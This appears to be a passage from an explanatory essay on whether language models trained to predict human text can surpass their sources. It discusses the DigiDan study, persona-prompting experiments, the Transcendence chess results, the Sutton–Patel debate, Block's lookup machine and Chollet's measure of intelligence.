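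The philosopher Daniel Dennett took part in an early experiment on how well a model could imitate a particular thinker. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, trained GPT-3 further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They wrote ten questions about themes from his work, including consciousness, free will and God. Dennett wrote an answer of 40 to 122 words to each.

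The researchers then presented each question to the model as part of an interview in which Dennett was the next to speak. They collected four answers to each question and cut them to about the length of Dennett's. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett's view in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select the best answers.

Participants saw the five answers to a question and had to guess which was Dennett's. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. The researchers had expected experts on his work to be right at least 80% of the time, but the 25 experts got 51%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog, more than half of whom had advanced degrees in the subject, got 48%. Another 98 people, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, tried to pick out the "actual human philosopher" and got 24%, not significantly better than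 chance.

A superficial clue raised even the experts' modest score. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames. On the other eight questions, the experts averaged about 44%.

The model was not copying passages. A plagiarism checker found none that resembled the works used for training, and a search for matching strings of six or more words found 21, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". But if Dennett had defended a view in a dozen articles, the model could still restate it in new words without having reached it by argument.

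The question of whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs shows the difference between a person and his published record. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose the model's answer that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, and eight chose another of the model's answers.

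Experts later told the researchers that Dennett's real answer seemed to conflict with his early work, which could be read as generous about attributing beliefs to machines. Dennett said he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think chess computers are very limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs about the pieces. The experts may therefore have been judging which answer best fitted his books. A model trained on those books has an advantage by that standard, even over Dennett when he chooses to joke.

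Schwitzgebel and colleagues used the experts' difficulty as an indirect measure of quality and judged that the quality was often very high. But they also wrote that their model, DigiDan, "did not reliably produce outputs representing Dennett's views". One of its answers said that chimpanzees were very unlikely to suffer and went on to discuss the treatment of stones. The experts rated this answer 1.2 out of 5 on average for resemblance to Dennett.

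The researchers also stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a questioner can hold a long conversation and follow up on the answers. They assumed Dennett experts would have identified the model in a real Turing test. They thought DigiDan had no philosophical opinions.

The result does show that a model from 2020, with some extra training, could write a relevant and coherent paragraph that a specialist might attribute to Dennett. This concerns style and stated opinions, the first two rows of the table. None of the ten questions required a reply to an argument that Dennett had never encountered. The researchers chose themes from across his work, so the training material largely contained his views on them.

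Newer models write much better than GPT-3 and might well fool more experts, but repeating the experiment with the same kind of questions would still reveal little about whether they can reach new conclusions. A better test would ask a model to reply to a philosophical argument published after its knowledge cutoff, then have judges who don't know who wrote the reply assess whether it is sound. It wouldn't matter if they could tell from the style that a machine wrote it, just as recognizing Dennett from "Dave" and "Jerry" didn't show that he was the better philosopher.

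### Expert and toddler personas

Other researchers have measured whether playing an able person helps a model answer correctly. A persona is the character or author that a user tells a model to speak as. Guides to using language models often recommend an expert persona. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on six models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

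The study used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the subject get about 65%. It also used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Some prompts described the model as a world-class expert in a particular subject. Others described it as a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

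On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from an expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained from all five expert personas, including 8.9 percentage points from the engineering expert. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no such gain.

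The personas with little knowledge often reduced accuracy. All three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler did so for GPT-4o. However, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points on the same test. Basil and colleagues treat this gain and the earlier one as quirks of the particular models.

Their design limits what the lack of improvement can show. The standard GPQA instruction, which they used throughout, already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". They were therefore comparing an expert with an intelligent assistant, and a model already trying to answer correctly may have had little to gain from the change. Multiple-choice questions with known answers also can't show whether a persona helps a model discover anything.

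*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it miscounted the outcomes.

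The expert personas did help with some tasks in which another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long persona descriptions raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format that suited the grader, and say the persona added no factual knowledge.

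Some of the gains did not depend on the persona's expertise. For models trained on the written-out reasoning of a stronger model, every persona improved scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its supposed field. The researchers suggest that any long, structured prompt triggered the kind of reasoning the models had practised. Someone who compares "You are Einstein" only with a blank prompt could easily mistake this effect for a benefit of the Einstein persona.

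Hu and colleagues also built a system called PRISM, which trains a model to use persona-like behaviour only where it seems to help. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score across all tasks rose from 71.8 to 73.5, but accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7%. They conclude that a persona "can only amplify behaviors that survived the training". They tested only small models, of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. They cite earlier studies with conflicting results, including some in which role-play improved reasoning, one that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles, and one in which models failed to imitate weaker performers.

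### Why a role can hide ability

A model might be trained on pupils' addition homework, with the teacher's mark at the top of each page. On a page marked 3 out of 10, the model should expect many wrong answers. If the page asks for 417 + 268, the model may put most of its probability on plausible mistakes, even if it could work out that the answer is 685. On a page marked 10 out of 10, it would give the correct answer.

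The low mark hides an ability the model has, but writing "10 out of 10" at the top won't help a model that has never learned to add. It might imitate the layout of a good pupil's page but get the totals wrong. Sutskever's suggestion is like writing a higher mark than any pupil has ever received. It could work only if the model had learned what makes the better pupils' answers better.

This explains why the results for weak and expert personas need not be symmetrical. When o4-mini answered fewer questions correctly as a toddler, it still had the knowledge it used without the persona. So a low score in a role is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. A higher score in an expert role, like Gemini 2.0 Flash's, could mean that the usual prompt had not brought out everything the model could do.

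A prompt that includes a textbook or a worked solution can supply knowledge, but "You are Einstein" contains no physics and doesn't change the model's parameters. If a model solved a new problem only after reading those words, the most natural explanation would be that it had already gained the ability in training and the role helped the model use it. Sutskever could accept this, since in his account the insight comes from training on data from regular people. None of these persona experiments has shown that a model has such insight, because none used problems whose answers were unknown.

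### Copying someone who learns

A model playing Einstein might also acquire his ability by working on a problem for a long time, as he did. Einstein later recalled that at sixteen, ten years before his 1905 paper, he first puzzled over what it would be like to chase a beam of light. He was learning during those years, and a model that copies what he said at each stage may still be unable to learn as he did.

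The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitation. Learning changes a person's brain, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can only use its temporary internal activity and the text it is given. Byrnes thinks such a model cannot imitate what happens in a learner whose own parameters change over millions of steps.

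In the discussion of his post, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Suppose someone trains a model on text with all of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, along with everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

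Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. A reader has to know how to multiply matrices before they can understand eigenvectors, for example. A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing each token. He thinks the model has to make sense of the whole subject afresh for every token, whereas a human student can spend weeks on one chapter until its ideas become familiar before starting the next.

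Another participant replied that a model can write notes to itself. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, its early layers can use that explanation when producing later tokens. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit it and to notice when it has misunderstood something. He agreed that current models were bad at this, but thought that further scaling might produce it. Byrnes answered that notes are only more pages of the textbook, so they won't explain eigenvectors to the model if no textbook can do so in the steps available.

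Transformers do have the limit on successive steps that Byrnes describes, but nobody knows whether it is strict enough to have the effect he predicts. It also matters less for discoveries that rearrange familiar ideas. Special relativity radically changed the concepts of time and length, but a reader in 1904 already knew about clocks, measuring rods and the speed of light. To learn linear algebra, the model would have to absorb many unfamiliar concepts at once.

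If the model in his experiment succeeded on questions that the textbooks didn't answer, that would refute his prediction. Failure would be harder to interpret, because so much of modern mathematics and physics uses matrices that removing everything connected with them might leave a model that was bad at mathematics in general. The experimenters would need to check that it could still learn another unfamiliar subject that requires fewer successive steps.

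## Can a model exceed the people whose text it learned from?

Patel expressed a common view when he suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might match people but never surpass them. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expect models to get better at approximating existing human knowledge without making another leap towards general intelligence. The argument is that training makes a model's text resemble what people write, and a model that copied human writing perfectly would be no more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

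Models can already write competently about more subjects than any one person can. People disagree about whether a model can do a particular task better than everyone whose text it learned from, and whether it could find something that none of them could have found.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, answered that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves. The writer only has to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them, as in Cao and Vempala's example. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply too.

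Another of his examples uses hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Anyone can compute a text's hash, but with a good function there is no practical way to recover the text from its hash. Someone making a web page that lists hashes followed by the original texts only has to run a program, but a model that could reliably predict those texts would have broken the hash function.

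Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. Scientists write the results section of a paper after the experiment, so they don't need to predict what happened. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about doctors who record cases of a new disease. The doctors don't understand the disease, but they can write down that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that learned to predict such fevers accurately would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

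Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors will make them when she plays you, but this doesn't mean she is as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a pupil always forgets to carry can predict that he will answer 417 + 268 with 675, while still knowing that the total is 685.

### What a difficult task can teach

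Yudkowsky concluded that a GPT model's training task is "harder than being an actual human", though he said that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than people in many ways. In the comments, Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, agreed that the task leaves room to improve beyond human level but thought much of the reasoning was wrong. He argued that knowing what a perfect score would require is very little help in predicting what a real system will learn. For example, people would benefit greatly from predicting lottery numbers, but nobody has learned to do it. Every real system has limited computing power and has to use it where it helps most.

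Human brains also face a prediction task with no upper limit. According to the theory Astral Codex Ten describes, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Predicting this perfectly would require understanding everything that can affect the senses, including, in Kulveit's example, the particle collisions that physicists analysed to detect the Higgs boson. Yet facing this task doesn't make everyone a physicist. A later comment on the LessWrong copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a similar example, offering the reader a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, in the next five minutes. Being given a very hard task and a large reward doesn't make the reader smarter.

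AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, and the difficulty of perfect play would be an odd reason to call this player brilliant.

Kulveit also questioned the point about mistakes. Some errors are random and can't be predicted. Others are systematic, and often the easiest way to predict them is to copy the process that causes them. For example, a program that adds each column but never carries would predict the forgetful pupil's answers perfectly, even though it can't add correctly. But it would fail on classmates who do carry, so a model that has to predict the whole class needs both procedures and a way to tell whose homework it is reading.

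Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting only the argument that training a system to imitate human text does not reward it for acquiring abilities people lack. He later confirmed that his claim was about what training rewards. A model that predicted text as well as the best human reader would still incur many bits of loss on the primes, the fevers and the experimental results. Any change to its parameters that reduced this loss without making other predictions worse would count as an improvement.

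This is a good answer to the claim that human text sets a ceiling, but it doesn't show that any particular model will exceed human level. As with the rare inferences in the detective argument, training may reward an ability that the model never acquires. A later reviewer on LessWrong also pointed out that the post's title is stronger than its argument supports. The training task is prediction, but that doesn't settle whether the trained model works by imitating people.

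### Copying human reasoning

Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a person would say, or "via" predicting it. He suggested comparing a model's answers when asked directly how a news story will turn out with its answers when asked to predict the words of a person reasoning through the same question step by step. If the second request gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human reasoning.

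Christiano thought that asking a model to guess the outcome of a news story directly and asking it to copy human reasoning would each be better in some ways. A model has absorbed a lot of unstated knowledge about news stories that people lack, which may help it guess directly. But human reasoning has useful steps that a model can copy, and they lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people use them. Christiano expected a model close to perfect prediction to have almost no use for this copying. He also expected AI to transform society well before models reached that point, so experiments would have to show which request works better.

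A model that depends on steps copied from people may inherit the faults of their methods, but it isn't limited to the results they have already obtained. Someone who copies a child's way of adding in columns can add longer numbers than the child has ever tried.

### Three judges

A model can also do better than its sources without having a better method, because combining many people's answers removes some of their mistakes. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right in two cases:

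- all three judges are right, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343;
- exactly two are right, with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

Together these give 78.4%, so the majority is more reliable than any single judge. With five such judges, a majority is right about 83.7% of the time.

Majority voting improves on the individual judges only if they make different mistakes. If each judge is right 70% of the time, but they all learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer, the majority is also right 70% of the time. Voting makes things worse on a question that misleads most people. If three judges each independently have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

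Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how its probabilities turn into output, can act as a kind of vote. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives a word a 60% probability writes it 60% of the time. Lower temperatures favour more likely words, and close to zero the model almost always writes the most likely one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out mathematically when this lets a model beat everyone it learned from. They assume that every expert answers the same range of questions and contributes equally to the data. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly then scores exactly the experts' average, so it can't beat the best one. At a low temperature it can, if its most likely answers are better overall than the best expert's.

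For example, suppose one chess player always finds the best move in openings and another always finds it in endgames. Outside their specialities, each picks at random from four moves. If a test is half openings and half endgames, each player is right 62.5% of the time. A model trained equally on both players' moves gives the best move a probability of 62.5% in every position and each of the other three moves 12.5%. At temperature 1 the model does no better than either player, but at a temperature near zero it almost always plays the best move.

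### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real chess games from the website Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of a game, one character at a time. The text gave only the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The highest player rating allowed in the training games was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third.

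The researchers estimated each model's strength from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model significantly exceeded its limit, as the theory predicted.

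The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably well and then ruin the game with one bad move. When different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move can still be the most popular one.

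The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data was less varied. They measured how widely players' choices were spread in common positions and found that variety fell from the 1000 data to the 1300 data to the 1500 data. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. This explanation is less certain than the models' ratings, because they could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, which left out most of the middle of the game.

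In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, developed the idea further using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge. They distinguish removing errors, selecting the right skill and generalising skills as ways for a model to surpass its sources, and find that several kinds of variety in the data help it do so. The chess result is evidence that a model can remove errors, but Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

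Voting can't correct an error that most of the sources share. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model that copies them at temperature 1 avoids it 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model falls for it every time. Similarly, physicists in 1904 generally assumed that two events are either simultaneous for everyone or for nobody, so taking the majority view would have made this assumption look more certain, though Einstein rejected it in 1905.

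A model might exceed the people whose text it learned from by using information about results. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, titotal argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that a text can give the outcome before the moves. If a model has learned from games that begin by naming the winner, you could start a new game with "This is a game which white wins" and perhaps get superhuman play.

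Conditioning on a White win could make good moves more likely, but their probabilities still depend on what human players did. Suppose that in some position White usually plays a move that wins 50% of games, but 10% of the time plays a better move that wins 90%. White then wins 54% of games, 45% with the usual move and 9% with the better one. The better move therefore accounts for 9/54, or about 17%, of White's wins. Knowing that White wins raises the probability of the better move from 10% to about 17%, but the usual move remains much more likely.

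### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a different objection. He said in an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025) that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen". People learn from the consequences of their own actions, whereas a language model learns what somebody else did in a similar situation and can't learn from its training text whether that was the right thing to do.

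Patel answered that a model can predict what a user is likely to say next if you ask it to. Sutton didn't accept this as a prediction in the full sense, because the model doesn't change when the user says something unexpected. Patel pointed out that a model solving a mathematics problem will sometimes detect that its approach is wrong and start again. But Sutton, like Byrnes, was concerned with lasting changes to the system's knowledge. He argued that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients and colleagues want.

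Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens is too sharp, because people often write down what happened. If doctors record their cases accurately, predicting the next word can mean predicting a patient's fever. But the model learns only from events that somebody recorded, and it can't test its ideas by acting. Suppose doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients, most of whom die. A model trained on the records will correctly predict that a patient who received the drug probably died, even if the drug helps. To find out whether the drug helps, somebody has to give it to some patients and not to similar ones, and a model can read about that trial only afterward.

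### Learning from checked attempts

In reinforcement learning, the score need not depend on what any person wrote. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, not from human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Sutton, who plays chess, was impressed by how it gave up pieces for an advantage that came much later. AlphaZero could try an unpopular move and learn from the result of the game, while the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 had no comparable way to discover that such a move was good.

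Developers can also train a language model by rewarding correct answers when a program can check them. A correct method earns the full reward even if none of the model's sources used it, so human text doesn't limit how well the model can do on these tasks.

Human text may still be needed as a starting point. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If the chance is one in a billion, it will almost certainly fail all 64 times, and training will have no success to reinforce. Patel argued to Sutton that imitation gets a model to be right some of the time, and that it can then learn from experience.

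Reinforcement learning can also help with a weakness of pure imitation. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one participant described the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a model trained only on human writing learns how people continue human text, but not how to continue after its own mistakes. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured, it may continue as if that were true and make more errors. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and the model never recovers, only about 37% of 1,000-token texts will be free of errors.

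This calculation is weak because it assumes that the model never recovers. In 2023, another participant reported that ChatGPT often improved its answers when asked to check them, though the first participant had seen it repeatedly fail to correct illegal chess moves. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in recovering because the model trains on its own attempts, and an attempt that starts badly but ends with the right answer still earns the reward.

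Sutton accepted that mathematics is different from the rest of what language models do. Patel had mentioned the models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since solved open problems, including, according to AGI Friday, the unit distance problem. Sutton said that a system can be given the goal of finding a proof and can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned by observing them.

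Checking is also much harder when results come slowly. Patel's example was a start-up, whose founder may wait ten years to find out whether it succeeded. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he helped develop, in which a system learns to estimate its chance of eventual success. When a chess program takes an opponent's piece, its estimate rises, and this rise rewards the move immediately. But the program has to learn to make this estimate from the outcomes of earlier games. It can play millions of them, while a founder sees the outcome of very few companies.

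Sutton and Patel also disagreed about whether language models are a good place to start. Sutton said that in AI, researchers who built human knowledge into their systems had always lost in the end to those whose systems learned from experience. AlphaZero fits this pattern, since it beat AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that started from human games. However, a beginner choosing moves at random will win some games of Go against another beginner, while random symbols almost never make a proof. Human text may therefore be much more useful in mathematics than human games were in Go. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilization to a dead end.

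Finally, Patel and Sutton disagreed about how far skills learned on checked tasks carry over to others. Patel argued that models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems that require many different techniques, and that programmers increasingly liked how models designed software, where many solutions are possible. Sutton replied that training makes a model solve the problems it is given, but nothing in the method ensures that it will generalise well to others. If a problem has only one solution, he said, finding it is not generalisation. And because language models have learned from so much text, researchers have to guess what the models had already seen.

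## Intelligence defined as learning to handle new situations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that always gives a sensible answer because somebody wrote the answer down in advance. He designed it to pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for perhaps an hour and tries to tell which is which. Block wanted to show that answers alone, however good, can't prove intelligence.

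### A list of every conversation

Block's programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

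The list is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and nobody can type very much in an hour. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might ask. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on its capacity to give sensible ones.

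Block's machine is like the table of sums, but it is harder to catch because its list has no gaps, so a judge can't expose it with an unseen sum as they could the table program. If the judge invented a card game, explained the rules and played a few hands, the machine would seem to have learned the game, because that conversation is already in the list.

Block also tells a story, which a colleague assured him was true, about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He is certain to score one point out of two, from either two draws or a win and a loss. That would be an excellent result for almost anyone, but it doesn't measure how well he plays chess.

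An obvious objection is that such a list could not exist. Block considered this objection, using the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block assumed, arbitrarily as he admitted, that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could go 10^1,500 ways, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 particles.

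Storing a single reply to each possible remark saves a lot of space, but not nearly enough. The judge can make five remarks in 10^75 ways and six in 10^90. Even if every particle in the universe could hold a complete reply, the machine would run out of answers by the sixth remark. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, works out more carefully how the size and density of a memorising machine's storage limit the length of the test it can support.

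Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's argument that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. Shieber (2006) similarly argues that passing can be sufficient evidence of intelligence if we ask for statistical rather than logical proof.

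These positions are compatible. Block's example shows that behaving intelligently and being intelligent are different, but the list would have to be so large that a long, free conversation is still good evidence that a real machine isn't reading from one. A fixed exam is weaker evidence, because the answers to 1,000 published questions would fit in a small file. Block also pointed out that a machine would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things. It might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks, such as picking out the word "father" and asking what else comes to mind about your father.

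McDermott, a computer scientist, doesn't accept that the machine is obviously stupid. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could, in principle, run it on every possible input and store the results, producing a list like Block's without programmers thinking up replies. If the original program had mental states, McDermott argues, we should grant them to this optimised version too. Block would disagree, since he held that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by cosmic accident. He thought looking up a line was too simple a process to count as thinking. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

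Whoever is right about the machine's mind, it works out nothing new during the test, because everything it needs is already in the list. One way to define intelligence is therefore by how well a system performs relative to what it was given beforehand.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, or "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Skill is how well the system performs a task, and priors are whatever it has before it starts practising.

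High skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess. Anyone who plays well must have learned, probably using abilities that would help them learn many other things. This reasoning doesn't work for a machine, because its developers can give it skill in two other ways.

Developers can make a program good at a task by building in their own knowledge. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric puzzles of the sort found in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer has solved the problem and the program merely contains the solution. Developers can also supply a great deal of practice. For example, a program could store a good move for every situation it meets in a video game and, in a new situation, copy the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would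 play well, but no amount of extra data about this game would help it with a different one.

Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It learned a restricted version with 16 characters, while the full game had more than 100. After training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

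How well a system copes with something new depends on how new it is, and Chollet distinguishes four degrees.

| Degree of generalisation | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases about which nothing was uncertain | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible continuation |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
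| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a range of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in abstract ways | Human beings |

The idea behind the bottom row goes back at least to René Descartes, who called reason "a universal instrument" in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reproduces. He argued that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every situation, and he thought it practically impossible for one to have enough of them.

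Chollet uses "generalisation" strictly. A hand-written adding program doesn't generalise when it answers 417 + 268, because its developer already knew it worked for every sum. A network does generalise if it answers correctly after learning to add from other sums. In 2019 he placed deep learning, the family of methods that includes today's language models, in the second row. Language models can now follow instructions on a huge variety of tasks, but their training text is also hugely varied, so the variety of tasks alone doesn't show which row they belong in.

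A problem can also be new to a system without being new to its developer. ANALOGY might never have processed a particular puzzle, but Evans knew what such puzzles were like when he wrote it. Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen. This is stricter than keeping the test questions out of the training data, because a developer can still prepare a model for a well-known test by generating thousands of practice puzzles in the same style. Some tasks in ARC, Chollet's own test made up of coloured-grid puzzles, are private for this reason.

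### The formula and two learners

For a single task, Chollet's formula is roughly:

score = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He measures the last three quantities against the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long.

- Prior knowledge is the share of the program that the system already contains before it practises. If it starts with 200 of the bits, its prior knowledge is 0.2.
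- Experience is the relevant information in the practice material that is new to the system, added up over every step and divided by 1,000.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing if you had both the starting system and the shortest program that gets all the practice examples right.

The full formula also weights each task by how much we value it, and averages over tasks and over the possible courses of training.

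Suppose learners A and B both score 90% on a new game, A after 100 examples and B after 10,000. A test of skill alone would rank them equally. Suppose also that neither has prior knowledge, that the difficulty is 0.5, and that every example contains 10 bits of relevant information that are new to the learner. A then receives 1,000 bits in total and B receives 100,000. B can receive 100,000 bits about a 1,000-bit program because it keeps failing to absorb what it sees, so the same information counts as new each time.

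| Case | Learner | Examples | Difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting point | A | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Same starting point | B | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0.0045 |
| A has a head start | A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A has a head start | B | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

When A and B start from the same point, A's score is 100 times B's. But counting examples alone can give the wrong ranking. In the lower half of the table, A's developers built in 900 of the 1,000 bits, so its 100 examples only had to supply the rest, and the difficulty for A is at most 0.1. Most of B's 10,000 examples repeated things it had already learned. Chollet doesn't count such repetition as experience, so B's total is only 1, and B's score is five times A's.

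Block's machine gets a score of zero, because it starts with the whole solution and leaves no difficulty to overcome.

Chollet's notion of difficulty conflicts with the idea that whatever compresses past data best will also generalise best. In one of his examples, the training data are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". A very short rule, "positive numbers are true", fits both but fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can take a longer program than fitting the past does. However, the longer program would have failed if −0.1 had been "false", as the short rule predicted, so the example shows that the shortest rule can fail but not that longer ones are usually safer.

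Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, since there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet recommends the more practical approach of choosing systems with similar prior knowledge and comparing how much practice each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. This is hard to do with a language model and a person. The formula counts only relevant information, so if the model solves a geometry puzzle, the formula would penalise it for having read similar puzzles but not for having read cookery books. Nobody knows how to add up everything in trillions of tokens that might have helped.

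### Legg and Hutter's measure

An earlier formal measure rewards success without asking how much the system knew to begin with. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

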